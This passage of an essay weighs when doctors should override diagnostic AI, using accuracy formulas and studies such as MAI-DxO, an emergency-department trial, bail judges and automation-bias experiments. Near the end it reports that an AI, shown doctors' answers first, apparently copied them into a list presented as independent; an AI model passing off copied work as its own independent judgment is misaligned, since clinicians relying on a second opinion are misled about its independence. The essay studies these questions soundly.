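½ + (*a* − *h*) / (2*d*)

of those disagreements. With records of 90 and 70 percent and disagreements about 25 patients in 100, that comes to 90 percent.

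By the same formula, a small lead in average accuracy can mean little in a single disagreement. If the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the doctor 88 percent, and they disagree about 22 patients in 100, the AI is right in 12 of those disagreements and the doctor in 10. The AI still counts as an expert in Millar and Kerr's sense, but if the doctor knows only that it disagrees with her, the chance that it is right is about 55 percent, little better than a coin toss.

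When a question has many possible answers, the AI and the human expert can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose that, out of 100 patients with puzzling symptoms, an AI and a doctor both find the right diagnosis for 15, only the AI finds it for 25, only the doctor for 5, and neither for 55. If they never give the same wrong diagnosis, they disagree about 85 patients. The AI is right about fewer than a third of those, but still five times as many as the doctor. The AI is therefore the better choice if one of the two must be followed, but ordering another test may be better than following either.

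### A weakness the average hides

An average can be accurate and still mislead us about a particular kind of patient. Here is another AI that is right 90 percent of the time:

| | Patients | AI right | Human right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Common cases** | 900 | 855 (95%) | 630 (70%) |
| **Rare cases** | 100 | 45 (45%) | 70 (70%) |
| **All** | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 700 (70%) |

The human should decide the rare cases, which would raise the total from 900 to 925. The problem is dangerous because the overall results don't reveal it. If the experts' errors are independent within each kind of case, they disagree on 340 of the 1,000 patients, and the AI is right on 270 of those. We would expect the same proportion, 27 out of 34, from an AI that was equally good with all patients. Yet in the 52 disagreements about rare cases, the human is right 74 percent of the time.

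A published average of 90 percent also depends on which patients the AI was tested on. In a referral centre where half the cases were of the rare kind, the same AI would be right only 70 percent of the time, no better than the human.

A doctor who rejects the AI's recommendation because her patient is rare still has to name a group of such patients large enough to test, and show that the AI does badly in it. Rarity alone isn't enough, because every patient is rare if described in enough detail. The records may contain no other 57-year-old woman with this blood pressure, this murmur and this tracing, and one patient is too few to measure the AI's accuracy. If the group is too small to test, the hospital has to rely on the AI's record with a broader one.

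### When the less accurate expert does less harm

The comparison so far treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose 100 patients arrive with chest pain, 90 with a heart attack and 10 with a torn aorta, a far higher share of tears than any real hospital would see. As before, giving the clot-dissolving drug to someone with a tear is nine times as bad as making a heart attack patient wait for it.

| | AI | Human |
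| --- | --- | --- |
| **Heart attacks diagnosed correctly (of 90)** | 88 | 61 |
| **Torn aortas diagnosed correctly (of 10)** | 2 | 9 |
| **Total correct** | 90 | 70 |
| **Heart attack patients who wait for the drug** | 2 | 29 |
| **Patients with a tear who get the drug** | 8 | 1 |
| **Total harm, counting a wait as 1** | 74 | 38 |

The AI is right much more often than the human but does almost twice as much harm. It has, in effect, learned to favor diagnosing heart attacks, which scores well when most patients are having one. The human does less harm whenever the drug mistake is more than about 3.9 times (27 divided by 7) as bad as the wait.

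The subtraction from the start of this section still works if we add up harm instead of counting patients, so an expert who does less harm overall must also do less harm across the disagreements. The remedy is to compare the experts by harm before giving either of them authority. That comparison may not favour the human for long, because the company could set the AI to report a tear at a much lower probability. The hospital would then have to compare the two again.

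### What an override has to achieve

A doctor who is wrong in most of her disagreements with an AI can still improve on its record if she overrides it mainly in cases where she is right. In the first example, the AI is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements and the doctor in 7. If she overrides the AI in 8 of them and is right in 6, she corrects six errors and introduces two, so the number of correct decisions rises from 90 to 94.

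In general, if she overrides the AI for *n* patients and is right about a share *q* of them, the number of correct decisions changes by

*n* × (2*q* − 1).

On a yes/no question where all mistakes are equally bad, overriding the AI improves results only if *q* is more than half. This is equivalent to the earlier condition on *c* and *f* but easier to check, since a hospital needs only a list of overrides and each patient's outcome. The condition doesn't include the doctor's own average, so a doctor who is right 70 percent of the time can improve the results of an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, and a better doctor who overrides carelessly can make them worse.

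The human expert is right in only 7 of the 34 disagreements, or about one in five. For her overrides to be right more than half the time, her rate of overriding must be more than 3.9 times as high in the disagreements where she is right as in those where she is wrong. In the example it is about 12 times as high, because she overrides in 6 of the 7 disagreements where she is right and only 2 of the 27 where she is wrong. If the AI were right 99 percent of the time and its errors were independent of hers, the rate would have to be more than 42 times as high. Experiments are needed to determine whether real experts choose their overrides well enough.

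When one mistake would do more harm than the other, how sure a doctor must be to override the AI depends on what it recommended. Suppose the AI recommends a clot-dissolving drug, but the doctor wants to withhold it because she suspects a tear. If wrongly giving the drug is nine times as harmful as wrongly withholding it, she should override the AI if she has more than a 10 percent chance of being right. If the AI recommends withholding the drug and she wants to give it, she needs more than a 90 percent chance. Because a single rule for all overrides would be too strict about withholding the drug or too lenient about giving it, a hospital could let any doctor withhold it on a reasonable suspicion but require very strong evidence to give it against the AI's advice.

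### The broken leg

Meehl's example of a broken leg gives a reason that plainly meets the standard. A formula that uses facts about a professor gives a 90 percent chance that he will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare that its makers may never have seen one in their data, so it can be excellent on average and still be obviously wrong in this case.

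The professor's broken leg is unusually good evidence because anyone can check it and can see, without a theory about professors, that it will probably keep him at home. The mislabelled electrocardiogram is similar. But a doctor who thinks a patient "doesn't look like a heart attack" relies on a judgment that others might not share, and on a link between looks and heart attacks that may be weak.

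In 1957 Meehl wrote that an expert should overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". He worried that clinicians would see broken legs everywhere. Suppose that, in the 34 disagreements, 2 of the 7 patients only the doctor gets right have the medical equivalent of a broken leg, and she always notices it. Overriding the AI for those two raises the total from 90 to 92. She is right in 5 of the other 32 disagreements. If she mistakes some of these for broken legs too, and is no better than chance at choosing which, each mistaken override lowers the total by about 0.7 on average. Three are enough to cancel the gain from the two real ones, and eight would bring the total down to about 86.

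The broken-leg example also fits Meehl's formula from the 1950s better than it fits a current AI. Nobody could tell the formula about the leg, but a doctor can tell a language model about such a fact, as Lange suggests. The facts an AI still misses are mostly ones that nobody has entered or had time to enter. The doctor can also be the one missing a fact. An AI that has read all 400 pages of a patient's record may take into account an old scan or a drug reaction that the doctor never saw.

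### Microsoft's panel of simulated doctors

To apply any of this, a hospital needs to know how an AI achieves its average accuracy. The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Emanuel and his co-authors cited as about four times as accurate as doctors, has one of the widest published leads over them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors, who between them rank the likely diagnoses, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, object to expensive tests that would reveal little, and check the panel's work for consistency. The panel then asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

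The researchers built the test from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI or the doctor starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. Another language model holds the full case and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the model generates a plausible result. A separate model grades the diagnosis and accepts one that misses a detail if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. This is a better test than a written case with all the facts laid out, and it partly answers Wachter's complaint about curated facts. It is still easier than questioning a frightened patient, because the answers are in clear clinical language.

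In the 2025 version, 21 generalist doctors from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked on the 56 most recent cases. The researchers barred them from search engines and language models, partly because the cases and answers were online. The doctors were right 19.9 percent of the time on average, and the best was right 41 percent of the time. MAI-DxO scored between 80 and 85.5 percent in its stronger versions. Much of that accuracy came from the underlying model, OpenAI's o3, which scored 78.6 percent without the panel but ordered tests that cost far more.

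The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. This time, some doctors could use textbooks and the internet. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) gives the scores as 83 percent for the AI and 36 percent for generalists with these references. 박's *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026), a Korean news report, adds that doctors without them scored 22 percent. Looking things up therefore raised the doctors' score by about 14 points, but the AI still led by 47. The ban on looking things up had made the doctors seem worse than they were, but it doesn't explain most of the gap.

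As Fox News notes, the doctors weren't specialists working together, though hospitals normally send cases like these to specialists. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such a system with one doctor or with a hospital team. I think the answer depends on who would otherwise decide. The woman with chest pain went to a small hospital with one doctor in charge, so a generalist working alone is a fair comparison for her. A university hospital with a cardiologist on site can learn much less from the same score.

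If both scores describe the same cases, the AI must be right in at least 79 percent of the cases in which exactly one of the two is right. That is a strong reason to prefer its answer to that of a generalist working alone on a case of this kind. But the overall scores don't show whether the doctors solved all of the cases the AI got wrong, or none of them. Nori and colleagues reviewed cases where MAI-DxO disagreed with o3 alone and found that MAI-DxO more often looked for evidence against its first idea. But a hospital deciding when to allow overrides would learn more from the cases where a doctor was right and MAI-DxO was wrong.

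A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. An AI can catch most cases of a rare disease and still suspect it too often. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and the AI catches 83 percent of those who have it but also suspects it in 2 percent of everybody else. It would raise about 24 false alarms for each case it caught. When the AI named the disease and a doctor doubted it, the doctor would nearly always be right, despite the AI's high detection rate. The 2 percent is invented, and the true figure could be much lower, but a test made up entirely of difficult diagnoses can't measure it.

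The *Science* version also included emergency cases. On these, the AI scored 80 percent and doctors scored 47 percent, according to the Korean report, so the AI's lead was 33 points instead of 47. On those figures, the AI must have been right in at least 73 percent of the cases that only one of them got right, down from 79 percent. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish how patients would fare.

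### Seventy-six emergency patients in Boston

A study with real patients comes closer to the rural hospital. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced internal medicine doctors on 76 emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. One of its senior researchers, Adam Rodman, wants clinicians to stay accountable for treatment. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method in more detail.

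The researchers took text from each patient's record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency doctor had examined them, and when they were admitted to a ward or intensive care. The AI and the two doctors each used this text to list up to five possible diagnoses. The doctors couldn't see the patient, ask questions or look at scans, though they could read the reports. Two other doctors then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked who had written a list, one answered "can't tell" 84 percent of the time and the other 94 percent.

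| Share of lists with the right diagnosis or one very close to it | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First assessment by a nurse** | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| **After the emergency doctor's examination** | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| **On admission** | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI did best at every stage, and its lead was widest when the least information was available. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not on admission.

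At the first assessment, o1 was right about 51 patients and Doctor 1 about 42, so there were nine more patients whom only o1 got right than patients whom only Doctor 1 got right. The split could be anywhere between 9–0 and 34–25, so o1 was right in somewhere between 58 and 100 percent of the cases that only one of them got right. On admission, o1 was right about 62 patients and Doctor 1 about 60, so the split could be anywhere between 2–0 and 16–14. If it was 16–14, the AI's better average would be almost no help in deciding which of them is right in a single disagreement.

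Brodeur and colleagues could settle this, because the AI and both doctors judged the same patients, but the paper's main text doesn't report how often o1 did better or worse than the doctors case by case. It does report such a count for two AI models in another experiment. On 70 published cases, o1-preview did better than the older GPT-4 on 17, worse on 5, and the same on 48. So even a clearly better model did worse in almost a quarter of the 22 cases where the two differed.

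A better average record also doesn't show which patients the AI got wrong. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield made this criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, noting that the errors might be concentrated among elderly people, those who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. In the study, o1 got 25 of the 76 patients wrong at the first assessment. In a sample that small, a weakness like the one in the table of common and rare cases could easily go unnoticed.

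The scores also measure whether the right diagnosis appears anywhere in a list of five, not whether a recommended action is right. For the woman with chest pain, the doctor and the AI might both have listed a heart attack and a torn aorta and scored well, yet recommended opposite treatments. In the same expert reaction, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release, because the study didn't test decisions made in real time. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors are often more concerned with what to do next than with the exact diagnosis.

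The sample also leaves out people whom the emergency doctors sent home. According to the preprint, the researchers chose only patients who were later admitted to the hospital. The study therefore can't show how often the AI would have raised the alarm over someone who was fine, or caught someone whom the doctors wrongly discharged.

In another of the paper's experiments, which used five written cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89 percent, against 34 percent for doctors with their usual resources. This task is closer to choosing a treatment, and the lead is very large, but five cases cover very little of medicine. A further experiment used 18 teaching cases, each with a list of diagnoses too dangerous to miss. The model named a median of 92 percent of them, which was not significantly more than experienced doctors or trainees did. Eighteen cases are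 too few to show that the AI and the doctors were equally good at this. Still, the study found the AI's clearest advantages on measures that count all mistakes the same, and no clear advantage on the measure that singled out dangerous ones.

Newer models would probably score higher than o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. But a hospital would still need to know which patients the AI gets wrong, how serious those mistakes are, and whether its doctors get the same patients right. Microsoft also plans to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, and Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that the study will compare the system's recommendations with those of doctors. If the researchers record both recommendations before the AI or the doctors see each other's, and follow the patients long enough to learn who was right, they could publish the four-way count that is still missing from both records.

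## How well human experts choose when to override

On a yes/no question where all mistakes are equally bad, a doctor's overrides improve on the AI only if more than half of them are right. Few researchers have measured this share directly, but many have studied experts who could reject a recommendation from an AI or a simpler statistical tool, and their results usually allow at least a rough estimate of it.

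### Disagreements in an online clinic

Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied 461 visits to an online urgent-care clinic in June and July 2024. Emanuel and Baker-Butler emphasise this study. The AI suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals based on a five-minute chat and the patient's health record, and the doctor made the decisions during a video visit.

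The doctor's decisions differed from the AI's recommendations in at least one respect in 199 of 461 visits (43 percent). Four experienced physicians reviewed all of these visits, plus a sample of those where the doctor and the AI agreed, and rated each plan from optimal to potentially harmful. When the ratings were weighted to represent all 461 visits, the AI's plan was rated better in 20.8 percent, the doctor's was rated better in 11.3 percent, and the two were rated equally good in the rest. When one plan was rated better, it was the doctor's about 35 percent of the time.

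The doctors did much worse with some symptoms than with others.

| Symptoms | AI's plan better | Doctor's plan better | Doctor's share when one was better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Urinary** | 40.8% | 9.2% | 18% |
| **Respiratory** | 15.9% | 11.7% | 42% |
| **Vaginal** | 14.4% | 14.4% | 50% |

Only about 32 visits were for vaginal symptoms, so the tie in the last row is weak evidence. The gap for urinary symptoms is stronger evidence. The comparison still favors the AI when mistakes are weighed by how serious they were. Reviewers called the doctor's plan potentially harmful and the AI's optimal in about 12 visits, and the reverse in about 3.

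The reviewers also explained their ratings for 111 disagreements in which at least one plan was inadequate or worse. The AI had the better plan in 71 of them, often because the doctor had skipped a test or prescribed antibiotics for a viral infection. The doctor had the better plan in the other 40. In roughly 12 of those, the patient told the doctor something that contradicted the chat, or the doctor could see on video that the AI's diagnosis was wrong. These cases resemble Meehl's broken leg, because the doctor had a fact that the AI lacked. In most of the others, the doctor made a better judgment, for example by not sending a healthy young person with COVID-19 to the emergency department. A rule that let doctors override the AI only on new facts would have prevented many of the doctors' 71 worse plans, but it would also have prevented these better judgments.

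However, these may not have been overrides, because doctors had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and nobody knows how many did. Doctors who read the advice might have adopted its good suggestions and disagreed only when they had strong reasons. If so, their overrides could have been right much more than 35 percent of the time.

The design also favoured the AI. Zeltzer and colleagues chose symptoms on which it had already proved accurate, and left out 133 visits in which it gave no recommendation because its confidence was too low. The reviewers knew which plan was the AI's, read transcripts instead of watching the videos, and needed a third opinion on 114 of the 199 disagreements. K Health, which makes the AI, paid for the study, and its employees took part in the reviewing. Nobody followed the patients to find out which plan would have worked.

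### Counting actual rejections

To count overrides properly, researchers need to know what the human thought before seeing the AI's answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before seeing an AI's diagnosis, and could then change their own. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33.

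| | Disagreements | Rejected the AI's diagnosis | Right when they rejected it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Professors** | 76 | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| **Senior residents** | 187 | 30 | 14 (47%) |
| **Junior residents** | 236 | 48 | 8 (17%) |

The professors rejected the AI's diagnosis about twice as often as the senior residents did, but they were no better at choosing when. The junior residents' rejections were mostly mistakes. Every group was right less than half the time, but a group could still improve accuracy at that rate because there are many possible ear diseases, so the clinician and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The clinicians were right in 33 of the 104 rejections, so the rejections lowered accuracy only if the AI was right in at least 34 of the other 71.

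The ten data sets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed mostly involve yes/no questions, so the threshold applies more directly. Judging by their averages, people rejected about 14 correct and 10 incorrect pieces of AI advice in every 100 cases, which means about 43 percent of their rejections were right. But many of these people were members of the public judging hotel reviews or videos, so the figure is only weak evidence about doctors.

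### Judges and hiring managers

Research on other professions is mostly about older statistical tools, which are much simpler than current AI. But it covers tens of thousands of real decisions that professionals made on the job.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large American city, who decide whether a defendant can go free until trial. An algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, then recommended release or detention. The judges could override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18 percent of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They detained about 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing, and released more than half of those it recommended detaining.

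By law, these judges could consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, so their decisions are easier to score than a doctor's. But nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if a judge had released them. To address this, Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so what happened when lenient judges released people helped to show what would have happened if strict judges had released the people they detained.

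The researchers also had to avoid counting leniency as a mistake. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them arrested again, even if she predicts well who is most dangerous. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they compared the rearrest rate of that group with that of the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores.

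Ninety percent of the 62 judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, a 15 percent increase over the usual rate. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime because they also depend on where the police look, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates.

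Hiring managers also seem to have chosen poorly when to override a recommendation. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. According to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, managers learned whether each applicant scored in the highest, middle or lowest group, but could still hire whomever they liked. Relying on the test made new workers stay in the job about 15 percent longer on average. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average, even when they had similar applicants to choose from.

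That comparison is less convincing than the one between judges and the algorithm. Managers who make many exceptions may also run unpleasant workplaces, which might be why workers leave. A long stay also doesn't necessarily mean good work. But if managers had used their discretion to spot excellent people the test missed, we would expect workers to stay longer under managers who made more exceptions.

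Doctors also depart from written guidelines, and most of these departures don't seem to help. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures. But some departures may reflect real expertise. They also cite a finding that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people do, perhaps because doctors know when the guidelines don't fit.

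### The judges who did better than the algorithm

About six of the 62 judges made more accurate decisions than the algorithm by overriding it, though it had a better record than most of their colleagues. Angelova and colleagues allowed for chance in identifying this group, which should not exist if Millar and Kerr were right that successful overrides are always luck.

They resembled the other judges in background, politics and years of experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked much the same on paper. The one clear career difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

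The successful judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. Judges received a report on each defendant that included details the algorithm ignored, such as a description of the charges or signs of mental illness. The researchers built a new algorithm to predict the successful judges' decisions from the facts available to the old one. The judges still outperformed it, which suggests that the extra details helped them. The less successful judges did worse than an algorithm that imitated them, which suggests that they used the extra details in ways that mostly added noise to their decisions.

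The less successful judges gave too much weight to factors such as an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, they put more weight on demographic facts such as race, while the successful judges focused more on mental health, drug use and money. A doctor who has just missed a torn aorta might similarly be too quick to suspect one in later patients with chest pain.

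*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats these findings as only suggestive because 62 judges is a small sample. Only six judges were successful, so we shouldn't conclude that one expert in ten can beat any algorithm. The tool was also a simple points system. A current AI could have read the whole report, which might have eliminated the successful judges' advantage.

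Still, a hospital could give more freedom to doctors whose overrides have worked. Seniority wouldn't identify them, so the hospital would have to score each doctor's overrides. If a doctor is right in 60 percent of her overrides, she needs about 100 of them before that result is two standard errors above 50 percent. The average judge made about 110 in three and a half years, but a doctor who rarely disagrees with the AI might not make 100 in her career. The hospital could instead pool the results of a whole department, or score doctors on old cases whose outcomes it already knows.

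### When the score itself is wrong

The most encouraging evidence about human overrides comes from a software error at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016, the county introduced a tool to help hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool used public records to score each family from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later be removed from the home or be the subject of another call. The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of the inputs, often by recording a zero where there should have been a higher number.

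In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and checked whether staff had followed the wrong ones. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of the families whose correct score was higher, and about 30 percent of the rest. The investigations suggest staff were right to treat these families differently. More than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated families in that range.

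Staff did less well when the score was too high. When the tool labeled a family as among the riskiest, staff were supposed to investigate unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. They investigated 66 percent of all families with this label and 57 percent of those given it by mistake, so they caught some of the false alarms but acted on most of them.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the staff's success. The staff had heard the call and could look up the same public records that the tool was misreading. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired after it was introduced might be less able to notice that a score looked wrong, a loss of skill that Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau feared.

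The staff were correcting a malfunction, whereas Millar and Kerr's question is about disagreements with a system that is working properly. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a score as wrong if it differs from what the tool should have calculated, so their results don't show that humans can beat the tool when it works. The results do support keeping a human as a fail-safe, provided that the human can see the underlying facts. But a human fail-safe is not enough by itself, because the staff didn't realise that the software had a fault, even though they made better decisions about many individual families.

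### Accepting bad advice

An expert who can override an AI can also fail by accepting advice she should have rejected, an error called automation bias. It leads people to either do something harmful because the machine recommended it or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers usually study both errors by deliberately giving people bad advice.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with severe breathing problems. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They assessed two cases alone, three with a reasonably accurate AI, and three with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*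 that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

| | Change in clinicians' accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
| --- | --- |
| **Standard AI** | +2.9 points |
| **Standard AI with explanations** | +4.4 points |
| **Biased AI** | −11.3 points |
| **Biased AI with explanations** | −9.1 points |

The explanations were coloured maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on. Some maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. This should have warned clinicians, but the maps made no significant difference to how well they handled the bad advice. Berger and colleagues also reviewed experiments with 16 versions of explained advice and found no clear improvement in people's ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

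Bad advice did about four times as much harm as good advice did good. If a share *s* of cases comes with biased advice and nothing else changes, the AI helps clinicians on average only when

2.9 × (1 − *s*) > 11.3 × *s*,

which means that *s* must be less than about 20 percent. This threshold would be higher for a better AI, since the standard model in the experiment added so little. The clinicians also had only a few cases in which to learn that an unfamiliar system was unreliable. In a hospital, they might notice after a month that it suspected pneumonia in everyone over 80.

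Training doesn't solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

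The doctors who got the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. An AI that makes serious errors in half its cases is also far from expert. The trial shows that trained doctors often miss such errors, but they might miss them more often if the AI were nearly always right, because they would have less reason to check.

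A warning about particular cases may work better than general training. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI were given ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which again contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a green, amber or red light that rated its recommendation for each case. Three other AI models produced the ratings. This group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

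The light seemed to help doctors override better, but they may have been deferring to the three models behind it. If so, a hospital could get the same benefit by comparing the models' answers and calling a doctor only when they differ. To find out what the doctors added, researchers would need to compare the doctors' final answers with those of a program that followed the light automatically.

Doctors who accept bad advice aren't necessarily eccentric or careless. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment in which doctors in a simulated intensive care unit chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommendations, some of them unsafe, and changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials. The doctors' first choices varied widely even for the same patient, but those who started furthest from the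 average weren't significantly more likely to accept an unsafe dose.

### Ignoring good advice

These experiments suggest that experts trust AI too much, but others suggest they trust it too little. *Man and machine* describes a study in which people changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) generally did better with an AI than without it, yet they were reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first impression. Automation bias didn't appear to be their main problem.

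De-Arteaga and colleagues offer a partial explanation for this conflict. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks such as flying a plane or making a diagnosis, where people could in principle check the answer. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasting, where even the best system is sometimes wrong and people lose confidence after seeing it fail. The pathologists don't fit this pattern, since they resisted the AI when making diagnoses.

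In their ten data sets, Berger and colleagues separately measured how willing people were to accept advice and how well they could tell good advice from bad, and found weaknesses in both. In one experiment, an AI identified fake hotel reviews correctly 87 percent of the time, while people working alone managed 51 percent, barely better than guessing. The people could have improved just by accepting more of the AI's advice, without getting any better at judging it.

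An expert who can't tell an AI's good advice from its bad advice will accept more of its mistakes if she trusts it more, and reject more of its correct answers if she trusts it less. Campaigns to change how much doctors trust AI can only replace some errors of one kind with errors of the other. When the AI is much more accurate than the doctors, more trust is usually better. But their overrides can improve on the AI's own record only if they get better at recognising its mistakes.

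Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Emanuel and his co-authors cite, suggests that people seldom manage this. On average, humans working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the combinations did worse at making decisions than at creating things such as text. But these averages cover very different tasks and participants, so they don't rule out exceptions like the six judges.

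Extra information may make an exception possible. Angelova and colleagues also cite a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which an AI's predictions made radiologists more likely to reach the right decision, on average, only when they also had information about the patient's context. This fits the results from the bail courts and the child-welfare hotline, where people overrode well by using facts the tool had missed or got wrong. It also fits the online clinic, where some of the doctors' best decisions depended on something the patient said or showed them on video.

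### Should the human answer first?

Making people commit to an answer before they see an AI's advice could keep them from being too easily led by it, but they may then refuse to change their minds, as people usually did in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model scored much higher by itself. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a better way of working together would help. They gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis of a case with the doctor's, listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised both. To test whether the order mattered, they showed some doctors the AI's analysis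 before the doctors gave their own, and had others give their own first.

| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| **Doctors without AI** | 75% |
| **Doctors who answered before seeing the AI's analysis** | 82% |
| **Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first** | 85% |
| **AI alone** | 87% |

Both groups did much better with the AI than doctors without it. The 3-point difference between them could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better than those who answered first. So the trial doesn't support the idea that answering first protects doctors from error, and it provides some evidence that answering first holds them back. It also doesn't show that doctors improved on the AI, since neither group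 scored higher than the AI alone.

Because the doctors answered before seeing the AI's advice, the researchers could tell what the advice changed. Scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw it and fell in 12. That ratio is good, but it doesn't measure how often the doctors were right to reject the advice, because it includes all the cases in which they accepted it.

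The trial is also less conclusive about order because, when the doctors answered first, the AI was given their answers before producing its own and seems to have copied them. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see how often all three of a doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list. They all did in 48 percent of the cases where the doctor had gone first, but only 3 percent of those where the AI had. Doctors who went first may therefore have done worse because their second opinion was less independent, not because they stuck to their own answers.

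A hospital can avoid this by hiding each answer from the other expert until both are on record, as the hybrid confirmation tree requires. The trial didn't test that arrangement, so we don't know whether doctors would then choose their overrides better. The hospital would still have good reason to adopt it, because it needs the doctor's first answer to tell whether she agreed with the AI or gave in to it, and a record of the recommendations she saw and rejected to find out how often her overrides are right.

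## What changes when there is no time to compare reasons

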